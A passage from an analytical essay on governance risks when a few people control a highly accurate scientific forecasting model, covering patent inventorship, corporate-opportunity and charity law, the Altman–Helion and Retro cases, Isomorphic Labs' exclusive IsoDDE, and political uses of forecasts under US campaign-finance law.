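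If a court decides that no human conceived the compound, the patent is probably worthless. The closest precedent is the Fortress Iron case. Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026) reports that the company lost its patents because it had left out a Chinese co-inventor. It could correct the mistake only after he received notice and a hearing, and it couldn't find him. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) applies the ruling to AI. If a lawsuit reveals that AI conceived the whole invention, no human can replace the wrongly named inventor, so the patent apparently can't be saved.

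The insider therefore has a strong reason to hide the predictor's role, and the patent system makes this easy. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg advises applicants not to write that AI generated the invention or identified the solution. The USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, and the EPO doesn't check whether they are. In *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), heard in the High Court of England and Wales, Thaler complained that an applicant who kept quiet about AI would have faced no objection. The judge called this "no doubt correct" but still ruled against him. Counsel for the British patent office had earlier explained that the office has no power to investigate whether named inventors are genuine.

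Knowingly making a false declaration of inventorship is a crime in the United States. But the meaning of "conception" in patent law is so unsettled that prosecutors would struggle to prove that the insider knew her declaration was false.

The query log is a greater danger to her. In a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*, a judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to produce about 20 million user logs with identifying details removed. Law360's *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights* suggests people challenging a patent may be able to obtain prompts in a similar way. A log showing the compound at the top of a list a week before the filing would be strong evidence against her. But someone has to look for it, usually a rival who wants to sell the same drug, perhaps ten years later.

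Patent offices' silence on the subject also makes it hard to measure how many inventions already come from AI. *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (Esfandiari, 2026) and *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (Brachmann, 2026) report rapid growth in patents on AI technology, but these patents may have nothing to do with inventions made using AI.

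There is some evidence that AI can help draft patents. Current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta told a conference that experienced attorneys in blind tests often rate AI-drafted patents above human-drafted ones, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. This help would be more useful to an insider with many promising compounds to patent.

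### Filing first

When two people independently invent the same thing, the patent generally goes to whoever files first. (American law favoured the first to invent until March 2013.) If a university laboratory finds the compound through ordinary research a month after the insider files, it cannot patent the compound and would usually need her permission to sell it.

The insider can use this rule to claim much of a field. A provisional application costs a few hundred dollars or less in official fees and preserves the applicant's filing date for a year. She could file on the top 100 compounds, spend the year testing them and pursue only those that work. The early date protects only what the application properly supports, so a rival could argue that filings made before any tests are only respectable guesses. Including results from quick tests in cells would strengthen many of the applications.

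She could also try to claim a whole class of compounds, but *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023) makes this harder. Amgen had identified 26 antibodies that lower cholesterol and claimed every antibody that worked in the same way, possibly millions. The Supreme Court held unanimously that an applicant must enable others to make and use everything it claims. Three mouse tests would not support a claim to every molecule that treats the disease. But a custodian with the predictor and an automated laboratory could test hundreds of molecules, and might then support a fairly broad claim.

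### Does a fenced-off field help or hinder research?

The law professor Edmund Kitch made the best-known argument for broad early patents in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* (1977), which compared them to mineral claims in the American West. A prospector who found ore at the surface could claim the land without proving that a mine would be profitable. Similarly, an inventor can patent something that barely works.

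Kitch called each such opportunity a prospect and thought a single owner would develop it more efficiently. Other firms are unlikely to invest in improvements without an agreement with the owner, who can stop them from duplicating one another's work. The owner can also pay for further research without fear that competitors will copy the results. Without patents, firms might explore the same idea in secret, fail, and leave nothing for others to learn from.

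The argument suits drugs, because few companies would pay for years of human trials if any rival could then sell the same pill. Kitch also thought patents reduce the kind of speculation Hirshleifer described. If Whitney could have charged a royalty close to what the cotton gin saved its users, the price of cotton would hardly have changed, and he would have had little to speculate on.

But the comparison with mining assumes many prospectors. If only one custodian has access to the predictor, it can patent most of the valuable discoveries before anyone else starts looking, and it may lack the staff and money to develop more than a few. A patent on a compound also covers later uses that the owner never suspected, so a custodian that patents a molecule with one disease in mind also controls its use against others.

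Merges and Nelson (1990), in *On the Complex Economics of Patent Scope*, gave the main reply to Kitch. *Complex Economics and Patent Remedies* summarises their objection: broad patents reduce competition to improve an invention, and this matters most in technologies where each advance builds on earlier ones. One of Kitch's own examples illustrates the danger. George Selden patented the combination of an internal combustion engine with a drive train, wheels and steering. A manufacturer infringes such a claim even if its own improvements made cars practical. In 1911 a court limited the patent to the type of engine Selden had used.

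How much patents hold back later research seems to depend on the field. Galasso and Schankerman's *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* uses the Federal Circuit's random assignment of judges, some of whom are readier than others to strike patents down. Invalidating a patent raised later citations to it by 50% on average, a sign that the patent had been holding back further research. The effect appeared in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs or chemicals. Citations are only a rough measure of research, but on this evidence a custodian's patents on chip designs would harm later research more than its patents on drugs.

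### Who owns the result

Under US law, an invention first belongs to its inventor, even if she made it at work. Employers therefore ask staff to sign contracts that assign their inventions to the employer, and small differences in wording can decide who gets the patent.

Mark Holodniy, a researcher at Stanford University, agreed by contract to assign his inventions to the university. He then spent several months at a biotech company called Cetus, where he signed a visitor's form that said "do hereby assign". His work led to a method of measuring HIV in blood. Roche later bought the relevant part of Cetus's business and sold test kits, and Stanford sued. The Federal Circuit held that Holodniy's immediate assignment to Cetus took precedence over his promise to assign his inventions to Stanford in the future. A custodian's engineer who advised a drug company in her spare time could give away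 the predictor's discoveries by signing a similar form.

Federal money had supported some of the research, so Stanford also argued that the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 made it the owner automatically. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Stanford v. Roche* (2011). The Act lets universities and other contractors keep patents on inventions made with federal funding, but they must first obtain the rights from the inventor. Since 2018, federal rules have required contractors to get written assignments from their technical staff.

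The Act also requires contractors to report such inventions and give the government a free licence to use them. Nonprofit contractors must share royalties with the inventors, so a university scientist who patents the compound the predictor found through the proper office can profit openly. These rules would not apply to LawZero's money from Canada and Germany, which is subject to those governments' terms.

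Even if a custodian owns the predictor, it has to get patent rights through a human inventor, and if there isn't one, it may have nothing to patent. It can still keep a compound the predictor finds as a trade secret, because trade-secret law protects valuable confidential information regardless of who conceived it. Secrecy works well for a manufacturing process but badly for a pill, which competitors can buy and analyse. It also suits the thousands of compounds the predictor ranks low, since knowing what not to test saves money.

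Gallini (2013) notes that patents can encourage people to disclose inventions they would otherwise keep secret. A strict requirement that a human conceive the invention would weaken that incentive, and could lead people to keep more of the predictor's findings secret. Secrets are also harder for a board to track than patents, which patent offices publish with the inventor's name.

### Publishing the findings first

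If a custodian publishes a compound before anyone applies to patent it, no one can patent it. Lawyers call this defensive publication. In 1999, ten drug companies and the Wellcome Trust founded the SNP Consortium to publish a map of common genetic variations, partly to stop others from patenting them.

Blocking a patent by publishing first is legally easier than getting one. In the 2005 prostate cancer case, the Federal Circuit held that an earlier publication can block a patent even if it doesn't prove that the treatment works. Publishing a list of 10,000 untested compounds could therefore prevent patents on all of them, if skilled chemists could make them from the description.

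Publishing a compound may not stop an insider from patenting it, for two reasons. First, US law gives inventors a year to file after their own invention becomes public. If the insider counts as the inventor and the custodian got the compound from her, she could still apply after the custodian published it. Europe has no general grace period of this kind. Second, the custodian has to publish before she files, which may mean within days of the query.

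The larger drawback is that companies may not pay to test a drug that anyone can copy. They might still patent a particular dose or formulation, but those patents usually protect them less. Some compounds are also too dangerous to publish. And a leader who decides which findings to publish can hold back the best ones.

### Assigning every invention in advance

The custodian could instead require everyone with access to sign a contract that immediately assigns to the custodian any invention they make with the predictor's help. California restricts an employer's claims to inventions that staff make entirely in their own time, but not if they use the employer's equipment or trade secrets. The contract should defeat the claim of an engineer who files in her own name, if the custodian can show that she used the predictor.

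It works less well if she gives the structure to a friend, who has signed nothing. US law allows an inventor to challenge someone who took their invention and filed first, but the custodian would need a human inventor of its own to bring the challenge. If nobody there conceived the compound, the custodian would probably have to sue for theft of trade secrets.

Assigning patents to the custodian also does little to stop its leaders from self-dealing, since they could license a patent cheaply to a company in which they own shares. A public trust could hold the patents instead and choose the licensees. That would help only if the leaders didn't appoint the trustees and the trustees could see the query logs. Without the logs, they wouldn't know which discoveries had been withheld from the trust.

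### Compulsory licences

Under a compulsory licence, a government lets others use a patent without the owner's consent, usually for a fee. This would stop a custodian from keeping competitors out of a whole field, but she would still collect the fee. Compulsory licences also would not apply to findings she keeps secret.

Kitch objected that any compulsory licence "destroys the prospect function", because the owner can no longer coordinate development. His objection is stronger for an untested drug than for one already on sale. Galasso and Schankerman's results also suggest that opening up drug patents would do less for later research than opening up electronics patents. Governments may also be reluctant to impose licences. The Bayh-Dole Act lets agencies force the licensing of federally funded inventions in some circumstances, such as when the owner fails to develop them, but no agency did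 so in the Act's first four decades.

### Raising the standard of obviousness

If most chemists had a similar predictor, they could produce the same list of compounds in an afternoon, and the top three would be obvious to try. The law professor Ryan Abbott, one of Thaler's lawyers, argued in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) that once inventive machines are standard in a field, patent law should judge obviousness by what people can do with them.

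There is some precedent for this. Kitch describes an antenna patent that a court struck down because engineers already knew how to search for the design, although they didn't know the design itself. The question here is what an ordinary chemist could have done, whatever method the inventor used. So it wouldn't help an applicant to reply that the statute tells courts to ignore how an invention was made.

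A higher standard could make many new drugs unpatentable even though they need expensive trials. US regulators partly compensate by giving genuinely new drugs about five years of protection from generic competitors, whether or not they have a patent.

The higher standard would also do little about a custodian with exclusive access. Courts judge obviousness as of the filing date, so they can't consider predictors that became common later. The custodian would keep the patents it filed while it alone had a predictor, and the higher standard would apply only to those who filed after similar predictors had spread.

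## Startups and side investments by leaders

A patent on a promising compound earns nothing until a company pays for trials and brings the drug to market. Anyone who owns part of that company can profit from the predictor without placing a trade or being named on a patent. A leader of the custodian might invest in a startup and then direct the predictor's answers or the custodian's money to it. Staff might leave and use what they learned to found a company. Or the custodian's owner might set up an affiliate and give it exclusive use of the predictor.

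Suppose a startup is developing a rival to the drug in the trial. It will be worth $90 million if the drug fails and $10 million if the drug succeeds. Investors who give the drug a 50% chance will value the startup at $50 million. At the predictor's 10%, it is worth

0.1 × $10 million + 0.9 × $90 million = $82 million.

A director of the custodian who buys a fifth of the startup for $10 million expects her shares to be worth $16.4 million. Her expected return of 64% is lower than the 80% she could expect from selling the drug company's shares short, and she may wait years for a buyer. But unlike a short seller, who can only wait for the trial to end, she can make her investment more valuable by putting the startup's questions at the front of the queue or keeping its competitors away from the predictor.

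Secretly buying shares in a private company based on the predictor's forecast would probably be misappropriation, since the rules against securities fraud also cover those shares. The rules are much less useful against a director who bought her shares years before the predictor existed, because she gains from decisions she makes at work rather than from a well-timed trade.

Suppose the custodian gives the startup a year of exclusive access for $5 million, when a drug company would have paid $50 million. The startup is $45 million better off at the custodian's expense, and the director's fifth of that is $9 million. If she owns a fraction s of the startup and a fraction c of the custodian, moving value T from the custodian to the startup changes her wealth by

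(s − c) × T.

A founder who owns 20% of the startup and 30% of the custodian would lose $4.5 million on the same deal. Nobody owns shares in a nonprofit, so a nonprofit's director with even a small stake in the startup has a reason to favour the startup.

### Whose opportunity is it?

In the United States, the corporate opportunity doctrine stops directors and officers from taking business that belongs to their company. The leading case is *Guth v. Loft* (1939). Charles Guth was president of Loft, a chain of candy stores with soda fountains, and was unhappy with the price it paid for Coca-Cola. When the company that made Pepsi-Cola went bankrupt in 1931, he and a partner acquired its formula and trademark through a new company. He then built up the business with Loft's money, credit, staff and factory, and sold the drink in Loft's stores. The Delaware Supreme Court made him hand over his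 Pepsi shares to Loft.

Under the test in *Guth*, an officer may not take an opportunity for himself if

- the company can afford it,
- it falls within the company's line of business,
- the company has an interest or a reasonable expectancy in it, and
- taking it would set his interests against the company's.

The same court showed the limits of the test in *Broz v. Cellular Information Systems* (1996). Robert Broz owned a mobile phone company and sat on the board of another, Cellular Information Systems. A broker offered Broz's company a licence to provide service in part of rural Michigan, and he bought it without formally asking the Cellular Information Systems board. The court ruled for Broz. Cellular Information Systems had recently come out of bankruptcy, was selling licences and couldn't have afforded this one. The broker had approached Broz as the owner of his own company, and the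 directors he spoke to informally weren't interested. The judges said that no single factor decides such a case. A director doesn't have to present the opportunity to the board, but doing so gives him a "safe harbor" if the board turns it down.

The director who invests in the rival treatment looks more like Guth than Broz. She found the opportunity by using the custodian's predictor, much as Guth used Loft's factory, whereas a broker brought Broz his. A custodian with hundreds of millions of dollars could afford to buy a fifth of a $50 million startup. She might argue that the custodian sells forecasts and doesn't invest in drugs, but Delaware courts include in a company's "line of business" activities to which it could naturally adapt. If she loses, a court can make her transfer the shares to the custodian, including any increase in their value.

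She can avoid this by getting the board to decline the investment first, but that protects the custodian only if the directors know the prediction. If she tells them only that she likes a small biotech company, they will probably pass. They might want the shares for the custodian if they also knew that the predictor gives the company's main competitor a 10% chance of success.

Since 2000, Delaware has let companies give up in advance their interest in whole classes of business opportunities. Venture capitalists often ask for these waivers because they sit on the boards of many competing startups. A founder could have the custodian waive its interest in biotech investments before anyone has trained the predictor. The waiver wouldn't clearly allow her to use the custodian's confidential forecasts, but it would remove the simplest claim against her, that she took an opportunity belonging to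 the custodian.

### The strict English rule

Under English law, whether a leader may keep a side investment does not depend on whether the custodian could have afforded it. In *Keech v. Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The Lord Chancellor made the trustee give the child the lease and the profits. The Lord Chancellor admitted it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind" who could not have the lease, but he worried that trustees would seldom try hard to renew a lease for a child if they could have it themselves.

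*Boardman v. Phipps* (1966) concerned Tom Boardman, the solicitor to a family trust that owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a struggling textile company. While representing the trust, he and one of its beneficiaries learned a great deal about the company's assets. They thought new management could make the company profitable, but the trust couldn't buy more shares without a court's permission, and one trustee said he wouldn't consider asking for it. So the two men bought almost all the remaining shares with their own money and reorganised the company. They made about £75,000, and the trust made about £47,000 on the shares it already held.

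The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three votes to two that they had to hand over their profits. They had acted honestly and the trust had gained, but they had profited from knowledge and opportunities that came to them while acting for the trust, and they did not have the fully informed consent of the people they served. The judges did allow them generous payment for their work. Lord Upjohn, in dissent, thought there was no real conflict of interest because the trust was never going to buy the shares.

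Under this rule the custodian's director would have to give up her profit even if the custodian was bankrupt, had no interest in drugs and gained from the startup's success. A 2006 statute likewise makes it irrelevant whether a company could have used an opportunity that its director took, although fellow directors without a conflict can usually authorise the director to take it.

The strict English rule has an advantage in cases involving a predictor. To apply the Delaware test, a judge has to reconstruct what the custodian would have done with an opportunity, and the defendant usually knows most about that. She may be the only person who has read the forecast. The English rule requires only proof that she profited through her position without informed consent.

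Requiring staff to get the board's consent before founding a company may discourage useful work. If the custodian's scientists find a treatment that the custodian doesn't want to develop, patients benefit when one of those scientists founds a company to develop it. But a cautious board may refuse consent or take a year to decide. A standard policy that lets staff found companies on published terms, with the custodian taking a share, would reduce this problem. Universities already handle many of their scientists' discoveries this way.

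### When the custodian is a charity

A charity has no shareholders who could sue if it undercharges a director's startup. In the United States, tax law gives some protection instead. An organisation exempt under Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may not let its earnings benefit insiders. If it does, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can withdraw its exemption, but that mainly punishes the charity and those it helps. In 1996 Congress therefore added taxes on the insiders themselves. Someone with substantial influence over a public charity who takes more from it than she gives in return must repay the excess and pay a tax of 25% of it. If she doesn't repay it in time, she owes a further tax of 200% of the excess.

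These taxes also apply to companies in which a charity's insiders and their families together hold more than 35% of the votes. If the custodian were a public charity and its insiders held 40% of the startup's votes, the startup would have to repay the $45 million discount with interest and pay a tax of $11.25 million. If it failed to repay, it would owe another $90 million. But if the insiders held only 20%, the startup would not count as an insider, and the IRS would have to show that the director herself had received an excess benefit.

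The price of access will also be hard to challenge. The IRS presumes that a deal is fair if independent directors approve it, rely on comparable prices and record their reasons at the time. Nobody else sells access to a predictor as good as the custodian's, so there are no comparable prices. The directors might commission a valuation instead, and the IRS would have little evidence to dispute it.

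A separate rule forbids a charity from serving private interests more than incidentally, even those of outsiders. In 1989 the US Tax Court denied tax exemption to a school for campaign workers because nearly all its graduates went to work for Republicans. By similar reasoning, a charity that gave one startup sole use of its predictor might break this rule even if none of the charity's directors owned shares in the startup. Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, face stricter rules that ban most deals with insiders, even on fair terms.

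### GPT-4b micro and Retro Biosciences

OpenAI, which a charity controls, has already built a scientific model with Retro Biosciences, a longevity startup in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new GPT-4b micro model optimizes proteins for longevity research* puts his investment at $180 million. The model, GPT-4b micro, proposes new versions of proteins. It produces designs instead of probabilities, so it isn't a scientific predictor, but it raises the same question about who gets access.

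OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) reports that Retro's scientists used the model to redesign two of the Yamanaka factors, proteins that turn ordinary adult cells back into stem cells. The natural proteins typically convert fewer than 0.1% of cells. More than 30% of the model's versions of one, SOX2, switched on stem-cell markers better than the natural form did, compared with under 10% in typical screens. Nearly half of its versions of the other, KLF4, beat the best mixtures from the SOX2 tests, whereas human experts had earlier succeeded in one of 19 attempts. The redesigned proteins raised the levels of the markers more than 50-fold. Cells treated with them also showed less DNA damage after a toxic drug than cells treated with the natural versions.

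These experiments were on cells, and any treatment based on them would still need years of trials. But a startup whose attempts succeed one time in three has a large advantage over others that succeed less than one time in ten. OpenAI made the findings in early 2025 and published its account that August so that others in the field could build on them. It didn't release the model, which it described as "not broadly available".

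At the end of its account, OpenAI disclosed that Altman was an investor in Retro and said its research team had formed the collaboration. If so, Altman did not personally direct the model to a company he had invested in. The disclosure also counts in OpenAI's favour. But staff usually know which companies their chief executive has invested in, and may favour them without being told to. Whether Retro got unusually good terms depends on what it contributed and whether competitors could have had the same deal. OpenAI's account doesn't settle either point, though Retro did contribute scientists and laboratory work, which OpenAI needed to test the model.

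Altman's stake in Retro was worth $258 million at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Many things could explain the increase in the stake's value, so it doesn't show that GPT-4b micro made him richer.

### The Helion proposal

Altman has a much larger stake in Helion Energy, which is trying to build the first nuclear fusion power plant. He first invested in 2015, put in $375 million in 2021 and chaired the board until March 2026. At the trial of a lawsuit brought by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, he confirmed that he owned about a third of Helion, a stake then worth about $1.65 billion (GeekWire covered his testimony). Helion is an example of steering a custodian's money rather than its scientific answers.

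Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and vouched for it as a good deal. The two companies signed an agreement on future power in 2024. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and didn't sign it. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who has children with Musk, testified that a proposed energy deal with Helion was one of several incidents that made her worry about Altman's candour, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

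Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) summarises an April 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that Altman had also proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation of $5.4 billion. Helion was running low on cash and had fallen behind on earlier commitments. Some employees doubted its technology, and some avoided an internal channel about the deal because they feared their messages could end up in court. OpenAI decided not to invest.

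At a $35 billion valuation, Altman's stake would have been worth roughly $10 billion on paper. OpenAI's $500 million would have helped raise his paper wealth by more than $8 billion. The formula (s − c) × T leaves out this effect because it includes only the value that moves between the companies. A new investor also sets a price for everybody else's shares, and others are more likely to accept a famous investor's price. But Altman could have turned the gain into cash only if later buyers accepted the valuation.

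OpenAI obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, and Helion has cited the contract in talks with investors. A purchase option can therefore help a startup raise money even if the buyer never uses it. Altman was not involved in these negotiations, according to the source for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and he testified that he didn't know the details of the agreement.

OpenAI had ordinary business reasons for such a deal. It needs enormous amounts of electricity, Microsoft agreed to buy power from Helion in 2023, and Google has similar agreements with one of Helion's competitors. A fusion contract could still be a good idea for OpenAI, but Altman's investment makes it harder to know whether he would have recommended Helion at that price if he had owned none of it.

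How much a leader can gain from a deal depends on the size of their stake. According to Reuters, Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in total in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. One of them, the chip maker Cerebras, has a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, but Altman's stake in it was worth $3.2 million. Even if the deal had doubled the value of that stake, he would have gained $3.2 million, less than 1/500 of what Helion's proposed valuation would have added to his wealth on paper.

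### The inquiry and the lawsuit

On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to Altman about conflicts of interest. The committee was investigating whether nonprofits' money was inflating the value of companies in which their executives held stakes, and Comer cited the Helion proposal. He requested, by 22 May, a briefing from an OpenAI officer and documents going back to 2015, including everything about an audit committee that OpenAI's board set up, after reinstating Altman in 2023, to review conflicts.

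OpenAI did not immediately comment on the letter (Wieder, *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*). Altman later said he hadn't yet read it but OpenAI would provide whatever information the committee requested (AllMind, *Sam Altman Defends Himself From Conflict Of Interest Claims At OpenAI Trial*). Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, testified in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies (Infinity Compliance, *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*). The committee had not published any findings by early December 2026.

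Ten Republican state attorneys general also asked the SEC to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before the company sells shares to the public. They argued that Altman's financial interests are only partly aligned with OpenAI's because he has no direct equity in it. In the formula's terms, his c is close to zero. OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June, according to Fortune (2026). A listed company must disclose most deals worth more than $120,000 in which its executives have a material interest, so investors would learn more about such arrangements. In a commentary for Fortune (2026), EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, urged the SEC to ensure that OpenAI discloses all its governance risks.

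Musk, who owns a competing AI company, sued OpenAI's leaders, accusing them of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. His complaint included the Helion dealings. On 18 May an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not rule on the merits, so its verdict leaves open whether Altman engaged in self-dealing.

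In June, Helion raised $465 million from other investors at a valuation of $15.5 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (Mathur, 2026) does not list OpenAI among the investors. If Altman kept all his shares, they were worth about $4.6 billion at that price. Some of the increase in value may reflect the contract with OpenAI, but Helion had also reported progress with its test machine, and demand for electricity from data centres was rising. Helion added $35 million to the round in September (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*). By October it was seeking up to $175 million in federal funding in exchange for a minority stake, according to *Helion Seeks Up to $175 Million in Federal Chip Funding* (EconoTimes, 2026).

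OpenAI's safeguards may have worked for the investment, since the company turned down a proposal from its own chief executive. They worked less well at keeping the board informed, because employees who are afraid to write down their doubts give it less information. Altman also said his recusals applied to "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". That leaves him room to suggest a deal and argue for it, which may be when a leader has the most influence.

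### Leaving to found a company

An employee with no power over the custodian's partnerships can resign and start her own company. The law generally lets her take her skills and general knowledge, but not trade secrets. A ranking of 10,000 compounds and a forecast that a leading drug will fail are both trade secrets if the custodian has taken reasonable steps to protect them. But she may need to remember only that the dose was too low, or that one family of molecules isn't worth testing, and a search of her files wouldn't reveal what she remembers.

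In the best-known case of this kind, Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded thousands of files before he left in January 2016 to found Otto, a self-driving truck company. Uber bought Otto within months. Waymo, which had taken over Google's project, sued Uber and settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. The downloads were central to the case against him, whereas someone who memorised a few of the predictor's answers before leaving would create no such evidence except in the custodian's query log.

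An employer might try to stop staff from joining or starting competitors for a year or two, after which much of the foreknowledge would be out of date. California bans nearly all such agreements. A good argument for the ban is that people who leave spread useful knowledge, and the law professor Ronald Gilson credits California's policy with helping Silicon Valley flourish. If the concern is that one custodian knows too much, former employees who start competitors may help. They would still be exploiting their former employer's secrets for private gain, but the public might do better than if the knowledge had stayed inside.

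Senior people have less freedom because their duties of loyalty can still cover an opportunity after they resign. In *Rukhadze v. Recovery Partners* (2025), a group of businessmen had been preparing to help a dead Georgian billionaire's family recover his assets, but left and did the work through their own company. They argued that they would have earned the same money if they had behaved properly. The UK Supreme Court rejected this defence, refused to relax the no-profit rule, and left them liable for about $134 million. A research director who used the predictor to plan a startup and resigned the next day could face a similar claim in England.

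### An affiliate with sole use of the model

The custodian's owner can put the model in a separate company and let only that company and its paying partners use it, without having to leave or hide anything. Isomorphic Labs, a London company that Google DeepMind spun off to discover drugs, is the closest existing example.

Google DeepMind had shared its earlier AlphaFold systems, which predict the shapes of proteins, with other researchers. More than 3 million people in over 190 countries have used the free database of predicted structures. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a more accurate system, IsoDDE. On the test cases least like its training data, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how possible drugs attach to proteins. On 334 difficult pairs of antibodies and their targets, it produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold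 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, an open-source competitor.

IsoDDE can also estimate how tightly a drug will bind, in some tests more accurately than slow physics-based methods that start from experimental data. Given only the sequence of the protein cereblon, it located a binding site that scientists had missed for about 15 years and only recently found by experiment.

Isomorphic kept the system to itself and published a 27-page report with little information about how it works. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who is developing open versions of AlphaFold, calls the system a major advance but says "we know nothing of the details". Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals points out that outsiders can't tell how much the results depend on private data from drug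 companies. Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, says the models are "profoundly different" from other efforts. The company doesn't plan to explain how, though he hopes its results will spur on other teams.

Isomorphic's exclusive use of IsoDDE is commercial use, not self-dealing, because the company built the model for its own business. Researchers who expected open releases from Google DeepMind may be disappointed, but that expectation doesn't create a duty to release the model. It would be different if a nonprofit had built the model with public money and its directors had then moved it into a company they owned. The directors would be taking the charity's most valuable asset for themselves, and the rules on insider benefits would apply to the price their company paid.

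The case for exclusivity is that it helps fund drug development. Isomorphic has deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions of pounds, and is also developing its own drugs. Partners will pay more for predictions that their competitors can't get. If anyone could download IsoDDE, Isomorphic would find it harder to recover the cost of building it, and investors might not fund the next version.

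But a drug company can already recover the cost of trials through patents on the drugs, whether or not competitors have the same software. Exclusivity is therefore easier to justify as a way to pay for the model than as a way to pay for the trials, which usually cost far more. It also keeps the best tool from academics who study diseases with no commercial market, and leaves other teams to spend time rediscovering methods that Isomorphic already has. Isomorphic hasn't started clinical trials, so it can't yet show that secrecy has brought patients any drugs sooner.

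This matters more the longer Isomorphic's lead lasts. Gabriele Corso, who helped create Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential to IsoDDE's results, because his own team is still making gains with public data. He calls IsoDDE "a new baseline to match — but also to pass". If he is right, Isomorphic's exclusive use may last only a few years, though any drugs it patents in the meantime would stay under its control for much longer.

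## Political advantage and the concentration of power

A leader who cares more about influence than money can give the predictor's answers to a politician. She doesn't need to trade, file a patent or own part of a startup, so no brokerage record or company register will show what she did. Money made in those ways may also matter politically, because a custodian whose wealth keeps growing faster than everyone else's might eventually be able to buy control of a government.

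### Helping a favoured politician

Suppose a senator is running for re-election on a promise that Medicare will pay for the drug in the trial. The head of the custodian tells her privately that the trial has a 10% chance of success. She quietly drops the promise, and her opponent adopts it. The trial fails two months later, which makes her look prudent and her opponent careless, and she now owes the custodian a favour.

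The predictor could also forecast votes in a legislature. For example, a bill to force the custodian to share the predictor might need 51 votes in a chamber of 100, with 48 members certain to vote for it and 46 certain to vote against. The predictor gives each of the other six a 50% chance of voting yes. The bill passes if at least three of them do, and the probability of that is about 66%. If the custodian finds arguments that lower two members' chances to 20% each, the probability falls to about 46%. Lobbyists also forecast votes, so the custodian's advantage depends on how much better its forecasts are than theirs.

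Forecasts of voters' opinions could help a campaign choose its promises. An opinion poll measures what people think today, but a good predictor might estimate what they would think after a recession or a scandal that hasn't happened yet.

An early warning of a crisis, such as a bank failure or an epidemic, can do a lot of good if it reaches officials who can respond. But if the custodian warns only an opposition candidate, that candidate has a reason to keep quiet and let the crisis damage the government.

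Early access to official statistics is a mild analogue. President Trump received the monthly jobs figures on the evening of 31 May 2018. The next morning, about an hour before their release, he tweeted that he was looking forward to them, and traders correctly took this as a sign of good news. British ministers used to see many official statistics up to 24 hours early. In 2017 the Office for National Statistics ended this privilege for its own figures to protect public trust in them.

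### When a forecast is an illegal contribution

US law bans corporations, including incorporated nonprofits, from contributing to candidates for federal office. A contribution can be money or "anything of value" that someone gives to influence a federal election. Under Federal Election Commission (FEC) regulations, free services count at their normal price, and discounted services for the amount of the discount. If the custodian usually charges $200,000 for a forecast like the one it gave the senator's campaign, it has made an illegal contribution of $200,000. The senator has also broken the law if she knowingly accepted it. A knowing and wilful violation involving $25,000 or more in a year can lead to five years in prison.

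The custodian may not have a normal price, because nobody else sells anything comparable. The FEC does have a rule for opinion polls, which are a similar product. A poll that somebody buys and gives to a campaign is a contribution. A campaign that gets the results within 15 days of the first recipient must count their full value. After that it counts half the value until day 60, 5% until day 180, and then nothing. A forecast of a drug trial loses its value all at once, when the result comes out.

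A custodian can avoid the ban by charging campaigns the full price. It might also be allowed to give them all free access. In 2018 the FEC let Microsoft give campaigns free extra account security, because the company had commercial reasons to protect its reputation and would offer the service regardless of party. Free access is much less useful for winning favours when every campaign can have it.

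Foreign custodians face a stricter rule. They may not give anything of value in connection with any federal, state or local election in the United States, or spend money independently to influence one. This would apply to LawZero, which is based in Montreal. But it isn't settled when information counts as a thing of value. The special counsel Robert Mueller considered this question in his 2019 report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, because Trump campaign officials had met a Russian lawyer in the hope of getting damaging material about Hillary Clinton. He thought such material could count, but noted that no court had ruled so. He brought no charges over the meeting, partly because it would have been hard to prove what the information was worth.

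### What escapes campaign law

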